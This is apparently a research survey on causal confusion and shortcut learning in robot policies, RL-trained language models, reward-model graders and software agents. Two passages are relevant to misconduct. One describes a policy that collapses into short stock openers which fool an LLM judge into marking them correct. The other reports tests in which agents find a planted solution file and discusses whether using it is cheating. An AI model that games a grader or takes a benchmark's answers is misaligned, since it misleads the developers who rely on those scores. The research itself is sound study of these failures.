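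The policy's accuracy on recordings is misleading because the expert's previous action reflects what the expert saw. When the policy is driving, the previous action is its own and reflects only the action before that, so it no longer carries information about the light. The policy never learned to get that information from its observations.

de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input of policies for several simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings that it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played. The same thing had happened in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that could not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4.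 Collision counts varied widely, but the number of times someone had to intervene also more than doubled, from 1.3 to 2.9.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that some cars in a driving simulator stopped and did not start again. Their policy received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In the training recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, which they call the inertia problem. To measure it, they counted failed runs in which the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds.

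Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and this kind of failure became more common as the amount of data grew. The policy trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions. They suggest that extra hours mostly add more of the same ordinary driving, so the moments when the car has to react become a smaller share of the training data.

Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image was a partial remedy. This pushes it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as traffic lights and free road, instead of relying on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting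 point, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

de Haan and colleagues proposed a more direct fix, which uses ablation during training. They train one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then let it act with various subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. If a subset includes the dashboard light, the car drives badly, so the search rejects it. Their method can also ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the narrower case in which the previous action is known to be the misleading cue, and its method needs only recordings.

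DAgger, a more general method, lets the policy act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reaches. A policy stuck at a green light then receives examples in which the previous action was to wait and the right action is to go. However, this takes a lot of the expert's time. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), every other form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and no one has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. The paper also notes that one earlier work attributed these failures to feedback rather than causal confusion. In feedback, a policy's actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data.

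### Do robots ignore their instructions?

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. They usually learn from human demonstrations, so they can pick up the same kinds of shortcut. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm. It lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, from 97% to 82%, whereas changing the robot arm's starting position lowered it to 37%.

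The model might have done well because it understood the new wording, so the team deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on tasks where the robot picks out one object, but it fell considerably on longer tasks. The team then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and in nearly every run they examined, the robot did the original task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. Success also dropped almost to zero when the team blacked out all the cameras instead. They concluded that models tend to ignore their instructions completely.

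This is unsurprising given the training data. In most LIBERO tasks, each arrangement of objects goes with a single instruction, so the image identifies the task and the instruction adds almost no information. Ahmed and colleagues found the reverse problem, where the question nearly determined the answer and the image added almost nothing.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) suggest two further reasons. A single demonstration can contain thousands of images but only one instruction, and a model converts each image into hundreds of tokens, far more than the instruction needs. They trained a model on short movements such as "lower the object", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the normal image, the robot moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with no image, and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Deleting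 the image may simply have disturbed the model, but the 35% result is stronger evidence because guessing would give 50%, so the model was following the image more often than the instruction.

Newer models score much better on the LIBERO-Plus tests. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites overall scores of 84% and 86% for two of them, compared with 70% for OpenVLA-OFT in the original study. These scores are weak evidence that the models use their instructions, because the benchmark rewords instructions without changing the task, so a model that ignored every instruction could still pass that part. The scores can also hide how a robot succeeds. In one run shown in the paper, a changed camera angle made the robot drop a bowl. The robot responded to the drop by picking the bowl up again and finished the task, which counts as an ordinary success.

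Chen, Hou and colleagues (September 2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, argue that the instruction selects a memorized movement, which vision then adjusts to the scene. They call this instruction-action binding and say "ignoring language" is the wrong description. They changed instructions and scenes for π₀.₅, one of the newer models, and classified what the robot did in 381 runs. It did the original task in 52% of them, another task from its training in 15%, and what the change required, or close to it, in 27%. In 4% its movements became incoherent, and most of the rest mixed parts of familiar tasks. A model that ignored language would not be expected to switch to a different familiar task when the words changed.

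The adjustment is clearest when objects move. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it, but when they swapped two objects, it often reached for whatever was now in the usual place. In all nine runs that combined the two changes, the robot reached for the wrong object but corrected for the shift. Nine runs is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if the robot was replaying fixed coordinates or ignoring its cameras.

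The team also replaced the internal state that guides the model's actions with the state from a different task. The arm then ended up nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. This shows that the internal state influences which object the robot goes for. However, the robot never completed the other task and stopped completing its own, so the replacement also disrupted its behavior.

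Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second newer model, GR00T-N1.7, but their account may not fit every model. OpenVLA-OFT could do some tasks without an instruction, so the scene alone was enough to select its movement. By the strict definition, π₀.₅ is closed-loop with respect to both the instruction and the image, because changing either can change what it does, but it often fails to combine them to work out which action the task needs. Removing one input at a time would miss this failure because the robot depends on both, but a counterfactual swap can reveal it.

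### Training that breaks the shortcut

If an instruction always goes with the same movement in training, a model can learn to match the two without locating the named object. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this. When Chen and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the original demonstrations, success on tasks that required a new action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

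They therefore added demonstrations where the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene is different, and trained on each original demonstration together with its altered version. When they swapped objects in simulation, average success rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, they compared policies trained on two sets of 400 demonstrations. With objects in new positions, the policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four layouts with paired training succeeded in 35 of 40.

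The altered scene has to look different enough for the robot to tell which movement it needs. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The robot could not easily tell the mirrored scenes from the originals, and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

The improvement also covered only what the new demonstrations varied. In one group of tasks, they varied the destination, but the object was always a bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, the robot went to the old one in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29 of 30 before the training. When the instruction named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl.

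In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tried to break three shortcuts at once on a real robot that puts objects into containers. A robot may reach for an object just because it is close to the wrist camera. It may pick up a bowl when told to push it, because the word "bowl" always went with picking up in training. It may also lift its arm after the gripper has closed on nothing, because a lift always came next in successful demonstrations. After ordinary training, the robot lifted in 82% of 50 trials with an empty gripper. Choosing several movements from one camera image may contribute to this error, but the team greatly reduced it by changing only the training data.

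They edited distractors into the wrist camera's images, keeping them off the path to the target so that the recorded movement was still correct. They also wrote more detailed instructions that described the right object and the action. Finally, they added segments of random movement and failed attempts, each relabeled with what the robot was actually doing, such as moving an empty gripper to the left.

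| Measure | Ordinary training | PerturBot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 50 object layouts | 42% | 84% |
| Picks up the distractor (50 trials) | 68% | 20% |
| Lifts after an empty grasp (50 trials) | 82% | 24% |
| Lifts after a secure grasp (50 trials) | 94% | 92% |

The samples are small. The 95% intervals are about ±14 percentage points for the 42% and ±10 for the 84%, so the overall improvement is much larger than the uncertainty, but the improvements from each change on its own, to success rates of 52% to 56%, are not. Each policy also attempted every layout only once. Still, doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised success to just 48%, so the kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

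The last row of the table is needed because a robot that never lifted would avoid every mistaken lift but would be useless. Similarly, without the wrist camera, the robot picked up the distractor in only 12% of trials, fewer than with PerturBot, but its overall success fell to 26% because it often failed to find the right object. To account for this, Liu and colleagues designed an offline score that is high only if a policy's actions stay the same when an edit doesn't matter and change correctly when it does. Across 36 trained policies, the score's rank correlation with avoiding shortcut failures was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

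PerturBot can train a robot not to lift an empty gripper, but it doesn't necessarily teach the robot what to do next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new labels can't add behaviour missing from the recorded demonstrations. If no demonstration shows the robot opening its gripper and trying again after a failed grasp, the robot has no example of how to recover.

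## How reinforcement learning can weaken the link between input and output

Reinforcement learning can teach a robot to recover from a failed grasp even if no demonstration shows how, because the policy tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. This works only if those actions earn different rewards. Otherwise, other parts of the training process determine how the policy changes.

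### Learning from a group of answers

Many methods for training language models compare several answers to the same prompt. The model samples G answers, y₁ to y_G, to a prompt x, and each answer receives a reward R_g. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

A_g = R_g − R̄.

Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

g(x) = (1/G) Σ A_g ∇ log π(y_g | x).

Here ∇ log π(y_g | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of answer y_g fastest. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. Researchers call g(x) a policy gradient.

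Suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

The same thing can happen at the traffic light. With the real payoffs, a group of four attempts at a red light might contain three stops, which earn 0 each, and one go, which earns −20. Stopping then has an advantage of 5 and going has an advantage of −15, so training favours stopping. Under the faulty score, which counts going on red as 0, all four attempts earn 0, so the policy learns nothing from red lights.

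Even the real payoffs don't help if the policy has stopped trying alternatives. If all four attempts in a group go on red, each earns −20, so every advantage is 0 even though every attempt went badly. If the policy stops at only 1% of red lights, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no stops.

A popular method called GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 then give advantages of about −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the same advantages, so a difference of 0.01, which might be noise, counts as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

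PPO, an older method, trains a second network (the critic) to predict the reward and uses this prediction in place of the group average. If all four answers earn 1 and the critic predicted 0.8, each has an advantage of 0.2, so training makes whatever the model happened to write more likely. These effects cancel out over many samples, but they add noise to a single update.

Developers often add two regularization terms that don't depend on the reward. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. (Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) An entropy bonus encourages varied answers, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. When every advantage in a group is 0, that prompt affects the weights only through these two terms.

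### Template collapse

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue that these leftover terms can gradually cause template collapse, where a model's reasoning still varies but no longer depends on its prompt. They studied language models that write out their reasoning before each action.

Let X be everything the model has before it starts to reason, including its instructions, its observations and its own earlier reasoning, and let Z be the reasoning it writes next. The definition of mutual information can be rearranged as

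H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), is the mutual information between the input and the reasoning plus the variety that remains when the input is fixed. Suppose a model works on eight equally likely puzzles and writes one of four equally likely reasoning texts for each, with no text shared between puzzles. There are 32 possible texts, so H(Z) is 5 bits, of which 3 are mutual information and 2 are variety within each puzzle. After template collapse, the model might use the same four texts for every puzzle. The variety within each puzzle would still be 2 bits, but the mutual information would be 0.

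Developers often monitor training by tracking H(Z | X), the entropy of the model's reasoning given the prompt, but this can be the same whether or not the reasoning depends on the prompt. To detect the difference, Wang and colleagues take each piece of reasoning from a training batch, calculate its probability after each prompt in the batch, and guess that it came from the prompt that makes it most probable. If the reasoning is specific to its prompt, most guesses are right. Under complete template collapse, where the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt at all, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1 in 8 for a batch of eight prompts. A continuous version takes the log probability of the reasoning under its own prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all the prompts. Both versions reuse the training samples and need no extra model.

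These measures test only the reasoning, so a model that copied each puzzle into its reasoning and then ignored it when choosing an action would score well. Lowe and colleagues would call this signalling without listening. X also includes the model's earlier reasoning, so on later turns a text may be easy to match because it repeats the model's own phrases rather than because it reflects a new observation.

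Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Training ran for up to 400 steps, and each step collected 128 attempts, 16 at each of eight problems. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

Without any countermeasure, the retrieval accuracy fell early in training while the entropy of the reasoning rose. Task success declined only later, so developers could get an early warning by tracking input dependence, but not by tracking entropy. Checking the format of the output would not provide this warning either, because some models produced almost perfectly formatted answers while their input dependence was low. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where the team measured its length.

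### Filtering by reward variance

The proposed explanation starts from a limit on the size of the policy gradient. When the advantage is the reward minus its average for the prompt, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖g(x)‖ ≤ C √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for prompt x and C is the root-mean-square size of ∇ log π. If the rewards hardly differ, the gradient from the task must be small. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this limit, so its updates become noisier instead of smaller.)

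Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the regularization terms was about the same in every group. They conclude that regularization dominates the updates from low-variance prompts and pushes the reasoning towards a template, because it does not depend on what the prompt requires. They also prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a template common to all prompts, at most a share 1 − α of the original mutual information remains.

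More training can make this worse. As the policy improves, it solves some problems on every attempt, so those problems no longer have any reward variance. The number of such problems rose during the experiments.

The team tested the explanation by training four separate models on Sokoban, each using only a quarter of the prompts at every step.

| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success | Input dependence |
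|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The proposed remedy is a filter that skips prompts with low reward variance. At each step, it ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, it keeps only the first two. In one Sokoban comparison, it kept 3.2 of the eight prompts on average.

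With PPO, the filter raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average also rose for every other algorithm and model tested, although some individual results got worse. With GRPO, for example, success fell by 3 percentage points on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery lake.

The filter depends on reward differences that reflect what the policy did. In tests that made FrozenLake increasingly random, the filter's benefit disappeared once 80% of the outcome was noise. Two identical attempts can then earn different rewards, so a prompt can have high reward variance and still give the policy nothing to learn from. The filter also can't correct a faulty score. If going and stopping both earn 0 at a red light, the filter discards every prompt with a red light.

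### How well does the explanation hold up?

The evidence that the filter helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the filtered Sokoban score is 28.9% in the main comparison but 23.6% in two others that used the same eight prompts with 16 attempts each. Without the filter, spreading the 128 attempts over 32 prompts, with four attempts each, gave a score of 24.2%.

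The link between input dependence and success is also fairly weak. Across runs with different filtering and regularization strengths, the best measure of input dependence had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 corresponds to only about 15% of the variation in the rankings.

Some interventions moved task success and input dependence in opposite directions. In one run, Wang and colleagues kept all the Sokoban prompts but only half the attempts at each, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another set of runs, the most successful filter reached 45% success with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, while training without a filter reached 17% with an accuracy of 0.54. Filtering by the length of the reasoning gave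 the highest retrieval accuracy, 0.91, but only 16% success.

The four models trained on different quarters of the prompts show that reward variance matters, but not that regularization is the reason. A policy learns little from prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward, with or without regularization. The two lowest quarters also had almost the same success, although input dependence fell from 0.81 to 0.73. In a separate comparison, training on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance reached 29%, compared with 17% without a filter, which is hard to explain if those prompts cause the damage.

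A more basic problem concerns the KL penalty, which is not obviously blind to the input. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against it is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[R(x, y)/λ],

where π_ref is the reference model. When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the best policy is the reference model itself. If the reference model responds to its prompt, so does the policy. Lai and Gershman's formula for policies with limited capacity looks similar, but in place of π_ref it has P(a), the policy's average behaviour across all situations. A pull towards that average does make a policy open-loop, while a pull towards a model that reads its prompt does not.

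Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix, where they prove that a policy close enough to its reference model has nearly the same mutual information between input and reasoning. The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause of the weakened link. When rewards are equal, it favours completely random output on every prompt, which would not depend on the input.

Suppose green and red lights are equally common, and a reference policy goes at 95% of green lights and 5% of red lights. The mutual information between light and action is 0.71 bits. If the rewards are all equal and the KL penalty and entropy bonus have the same weight, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to the square root of its reference probability. It goes at 81% of green lights and 19% of red lights, so the mutual information falls to 0.31 bits. The entropy bonus causes this drop, and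 the KL penalty keeps the mutual information from falling to zero.

The experiments don't clearly show that either the entropy or the KL term weakens input dependence. Input dependence fell sharply in the baseline run but stayed stable in runs that used entropy or KL regularization as the countermeasure. Changing the strength of these terms affected entropy much more than input dependence. The task gradient also remained substantial on some prompts with almost no reward variance, so noise from the task itself may cause part of the decline.

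Another possibility is that generic reasoning earns enough reward. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that training strengthens on one problem can spread to others, and the reward does not discourage it on problems where specific reasoning scores no better. Training on equal-reward prompts with and without the entropy bonus would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to leading models. The models in these experiments had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and most of the detailed tests used the 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban. A more capable model might solve the same puzzles on nearly every attempt, leaving almost no reward variance, or it might face harder tasks on which its rewards vary more.

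### Good questions that earn no credit

Reward differences can also disappear when a policy has to gather its own evidence. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to ask questions before answering. In MediQ, one of the paper's tasks, the model reads a short description of a patient and a multiple-choice medical question. It then interviews the patient, played by another language model, and chooses an answer. It receives a reward only if its choice is right.

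A model needs two skills to benefit from the interview, asking informative questions and using the replies. Suppose it asks a decisive question with probability q and uses the reply with probability u. If its chance of being right is 50% without the evidence and 90% with it, then

P(right) = 0.5 + 0.4qu.

A small improvement in questioning raises this chance at a rate of 0.4u, and a small improvement in using replies raises it at a rate of 0.4q. When q and u are both 0.8, each rate is 0.32. When both are 0.1, each rate is 0.04. Good questions add little if the model uses the replies poorly, and it has few chances to learn to use replies if its questions are poor. Each point of improvement in guessing from the initial description raises the chance of being right by almost a full point, so training favors better guessing much more strongly.

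Zou and colleagues call this condition information self-locking. They prove that when a model is weak at both asking questions and using evidence, a training step can improve either skill only slightly, so a model that starts in this condition stays in it for some time. The proof assumes that the model's ability to use evidence limits how much it gains from better questions, so it makes the explanation precise but doesn't test it.

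During ordinary training on MediQ and on a task about inferring a user's preferences, the reward rose while the quality of the model's questions stayed flat or fell. The researchers then kept the questions and replies the same but had a stronger system, such as a frontier model or a set of hand-written rules, interpret the replies. Question quality then correlated much more strongly with reward. The model's poor use of the replies had hidden the value of good questions.

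The team also replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown".

| MediQ accuracy | Normal replies | All replies "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

Training raised accuracy by 19.75 points with the patient's normal replies and by 25 points without them. Better guessing from the initial description could therefore account for the whole improvement. The trained model was more accurate without the patient's replies than the untrained model was with a full interview. A measure of how consistently the model kept to its initial judgement also rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

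The smaller loss after training could mean that the model ignores useful replies, or that it asks questions whose replies contain little useful information. Replacing a reply with one that supports a different diagnosis would distinguish between these explanations. The trained model may also be justified in revising its diagnosis less often if its first guess is right more often.

### Giving credit to individual steps

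When the only reward comes at the end, training penalizes a good question in a failed interview as much as the bad ones. Zou and colleagues correct this by labelling each step. A question gets +1 if the patient's reply reveals something and −1 if the reply is "Unknown" or the question repeats an earlier one. They also label how the model uses each reply, based on whether the model's stated confidence in the correct answer rises or falls. These labels are easy to produce because they come from the replies and from the answers already in the training data.

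The method then uses the labels to adjust each step's advantage. If an interview has P positive steps and N negative ones, the method adds λ/P to each positive step and subtracts λ/N from each negative one, where λ now sets the strength of the adjustment. The changes sum to zero, so they move credit between steps without changing the interview's overall reward.

Suppose an interview has two informative questions and three uninformative ones, and ends in a wrong diagnosis that gives every question an advantage of −0.4. With λ = 1, the advantage of each informative question rises to 0.1 and that of each uninformative one falls to about −0.73. Training now makes the informative questions more likely even though the diagnosis was wrong.

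This improved the final score in 27 of 28 comparisons with ordinary PPO training. Success rose from 18% to 80% on one version of the preference task and from 50.5% to 61.25% on MediQ. However, the ordinarily trained model in the "Unknown" test had reached 61% on MediQ, so some of that gain may come from differences between runs or set-ups. The models also asked better questions and made better use of the replies, according to both the team's own measures and GPT-5's labels. Repeating the "Unknown" test on these models would check this more directly.

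In theory, the method should help as long as more than half the labels are right, weighted by their influence on the update. The team tested this on the preference task by flipping labels at random. With 10% flipped, success fell from 80% to 40%, but with 20% flipped it was 65%. With half flipped, the labels contain no information, yet success was still 30%, compared with 18% for ordinary training. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a lot between runs, but the effect with accurate labels is probably too large to be due to chance.

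Adding the same labels directly to the reward was less reliable. With 20% of the labels flipped, this approach reached 32% on the preference task, compared with 65% for adjusting the advantages. A policy rewarded for each approved step can increase its reward by producing more of those steps, whether or not they help it reach the right answer.

### Graders that barely read the prompt

In the cases above, the policy became less responsive to its input because the reward was too uniform or too hard to trace to individual steps. A policy can also learn to ignore its prompt when rewards differ clearly between answers, if the grader's scores depend too little on the prompt.

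Developers often train one model to grade another. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, then used its score as the reward for a policy that wrote summaries. The reward model received the post as well as the summary.

Suppose instead that a grader's score depends only on the answer, so that R(x, y) = r(y). The same answer then scores highest for every prompt, and the policy with the best possible score is open-loop. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

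π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[r(y)/λ],

where λ is again the weight of the penalty. All of the policy's dependence on the prompt now comes from the reference model. Imagine that the reference model gives a certain generic answer 0.1% of the time, whatever the prompt, and that the grader scores this answer 2 points above all others. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the generic answer 0.7% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it does so 96% of the time. Here the reward breaks the link with the prompt and the KL penalty protects it, which is the opposite of the explanation for template collapse. Filtering by reward variance wouldn't help, because the answers to each prompt still earn different scores.

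Real graders are less extreme than this. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested open reward models that grade solutions to maths problems. Removing the problem changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 model-written solutions to each problem raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the reward model could not see the problem, accuracy was still 66.1%.

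However, these reward models do respond to the problem when it is present. Pairing solutions with the wrong problems changed the scores more than removing the problems did, and changing the numbers in a problem had the largest effect. A written solution usually repeats the key numbers from the problem, so a grader can check the solution's consistency without seeing the problem. But it would have much more trouble telling that a consistent solution answers a different problem.

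Newer graders also use the prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared graders' average scores for each prompt with people's average ratings of the same answers and found correlations between 0.40 and 0.58. The correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when every prompt was replaced with the same generic instruction, so the graders had been getting useful information from the prompts.

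This evidence doesn't settle whether the policy learns to use the prompt. Training on groups of answers subtracts each prompt's average score, so anything the grader adds equally to all answers to a prompt has no effect on their advantages. A grader could recognize which prompts tend to get good answers and still rank the answers to each one by general polish. Testing whether the ranking depends on the prompt requires pairing the same answers with another prompt that should reverse their order.

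Some policies have learned to give answers that score well for almost any prompt. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which the policy collapsed into producing short stock openers with no solution, because the language model judge kept marking them correct. The judge made these errors even though it could see both the question and a correct reference answer. Once every answer in a group is an opener that the judge accepts, all the rewards are equal, so the policy gradient can't lead the policy back to solving problems. The team trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples of these openers, all labelled as wrong, and the new judges almost never accepted the empty answers in later tests.

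## Agents and assistants that read evidence and do not act on it

Many language models now work as agents, which issue a command, read the output and then choose the next command. For a fact to change what an agent does, the fact has to enter the model's context (the text it is processing), and the model has to understand what the fact means for the task and then act differently. Better search tools can help with the first step, but they don't help when an agent reads the fact and carries on as before.

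### Leaving the solution in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by placing a complete, correct solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench (varied command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, it was an extra command. The help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task".

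The team counted a discovery when the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and an interaction when the agent issued a command that mentioned it, for example to open or run the file. Each agent attempted each task n = 10 times. If c of those attempts included an interaction, the chance of finding at least one among k randomly chosen attempts is

interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

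where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The team averaged this over all tasks and calculated discovery in the same way. An agent that opens the solution in one attempt out of ten scores 10% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 5. The table shows the results for k = 1 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | Discovery | Interaction | Success without solution | Success with solution |
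|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

On AppWorld, the model saw the command's documentation in 97.54% of runs but used the command in 0.53%. It failed more than half the tasks, so lack of need can't explain why it ignored the command.

The discovery figures mean different things on different benchmarks. An agent that lists the files in its folder sees the name solution.sh but not the contents, so it knows only that a promising file exists. AppWorld is the clearest case of an agent receiving the evidence and not using it, because the help text describes what the command does. The interaction figures overstate how often agents use the solution, because opening the file counts even if the agent then ignores its contents. On SWE-Bench Verified, the agent interacted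 with the solution in 17.4% of runs, but success rose by only 1 point.

Current agents respond to most of what they read, so Engländer and colleagues' description of them as "open-loop sequence generators" is too strong under the strict definition. An agent that looks up a phone number, for example, uses the number it finds. The failure occurs with observations that the agent wasn't looking for.

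### Reasoning effort, tools and training

More reasoning increased interaction with discovered solutions on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the chance that gpt-oss-120b interacted with a solution it had discovered rose from 17.65% at the lowest reasoning setting to 36.68% at the middle one and 45.69% at the highest. On SWE-Bench Verified, interaction rose from 0.8% of runs to 17.4%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

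The Terminal-Bench figures come from a prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. At the highest reasoning setting, interaction was 37% with this prompt and 23% with the basic one. The prompt that produced the most interaction also gave the best success rate on the original benchmark, which included no solutions.

Extra tools reduced interaction, the rate at which agents use a solution they have discovered. On SWE-Bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. They tested two models in two scaffolds (the programs that run the loop around the model). The editor raised success in all four combinations but lowered interaction. For gpt-oss-120b, interaction fell from 16.0% to 8.4% in one scaffold and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss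 this decline.

The team also fine-tuned one version of a Cohere model on a broad range of command-line tasks and another on AppWorld's own, narrower training tasks. When tested on AppWorld, the broadly trained version used the solution in 6.3% of runs and the narrowly trained one in 3.7%. The narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44% against 35%), but the broadly trained one was slightly more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (69% against 66%).

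The difference in interaction is small, but each of the three broadly trained models had a higher rate than each of the three narrowly trained ones. However, training on the test domain doesn't always reduce interaction. On SWE-Bench Verified, a version trained on software repairs used solutions at a rate of 21.5%, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on command-line tasks. The evidence against narrow training therefore comes mainly from AppWorld.

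Engländer and colleagues suggest that this behaviour comes from training examples in which tool output always fits the expert's plan, so agents learn to fetch what they expect and get no practice in changing course. The team tried three ways of training the habit away, including removing files and restoring them in the middle of a task, but none increased interaction.

### Would using the solution be cheating?

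An agent might leave a file called solution.sh alone because using it looks like cheating, which is arguably a good reason not to act on the evidence.

Engländer and colleagues used a language model to classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where they discovered the solution but did not use it. By this classification, no agent rejected the solution as a possible trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In most runs, the reasoning either did not mention the solution or mentioned it only in passing. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b included "solution" in a list of the available apps and then went straight to the instructions for the phone app.

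The judge had no category for concerns about cheating. It would probably have grouped agents that stated such a concern with those that preferred their own approach, so open refusals over cheating seem to be rare. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to use it in 45% of the classified runs, and some of these could involve unstated reluctance.

Changing the file name provides better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction rate was 37.1% when the file was called solution.sh and 37.5% when it was called README.md, a name that agents routinely open and that suggests nothing improper. If the word "solution" had been putting many agents off, the neutral name should have raised the rate more, unless the original name attracted about as many agents as it put off. On SWE-Bench Verified, a long file name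 with an instruction to read the file first didn't raise the rate either.

Prompts had a much larger effect. Interaction on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53% when the agent was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant. It rose to 95% when the agent was told to find and run the solution file. The agents could clearly use the file, but an instruction to run it also gives permission, so this result fits both explanations.

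Concern about cheating is unlikely to explain most of the gap on Terminal-Bench. It is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the gap is largest and the help text openly offers the complete answer. A good way to test this would be to describe the AppWorld command neutrally, or to tell agents, without pointing to the command, that they may use anything they find.

### Understanding a condition and then overriding it

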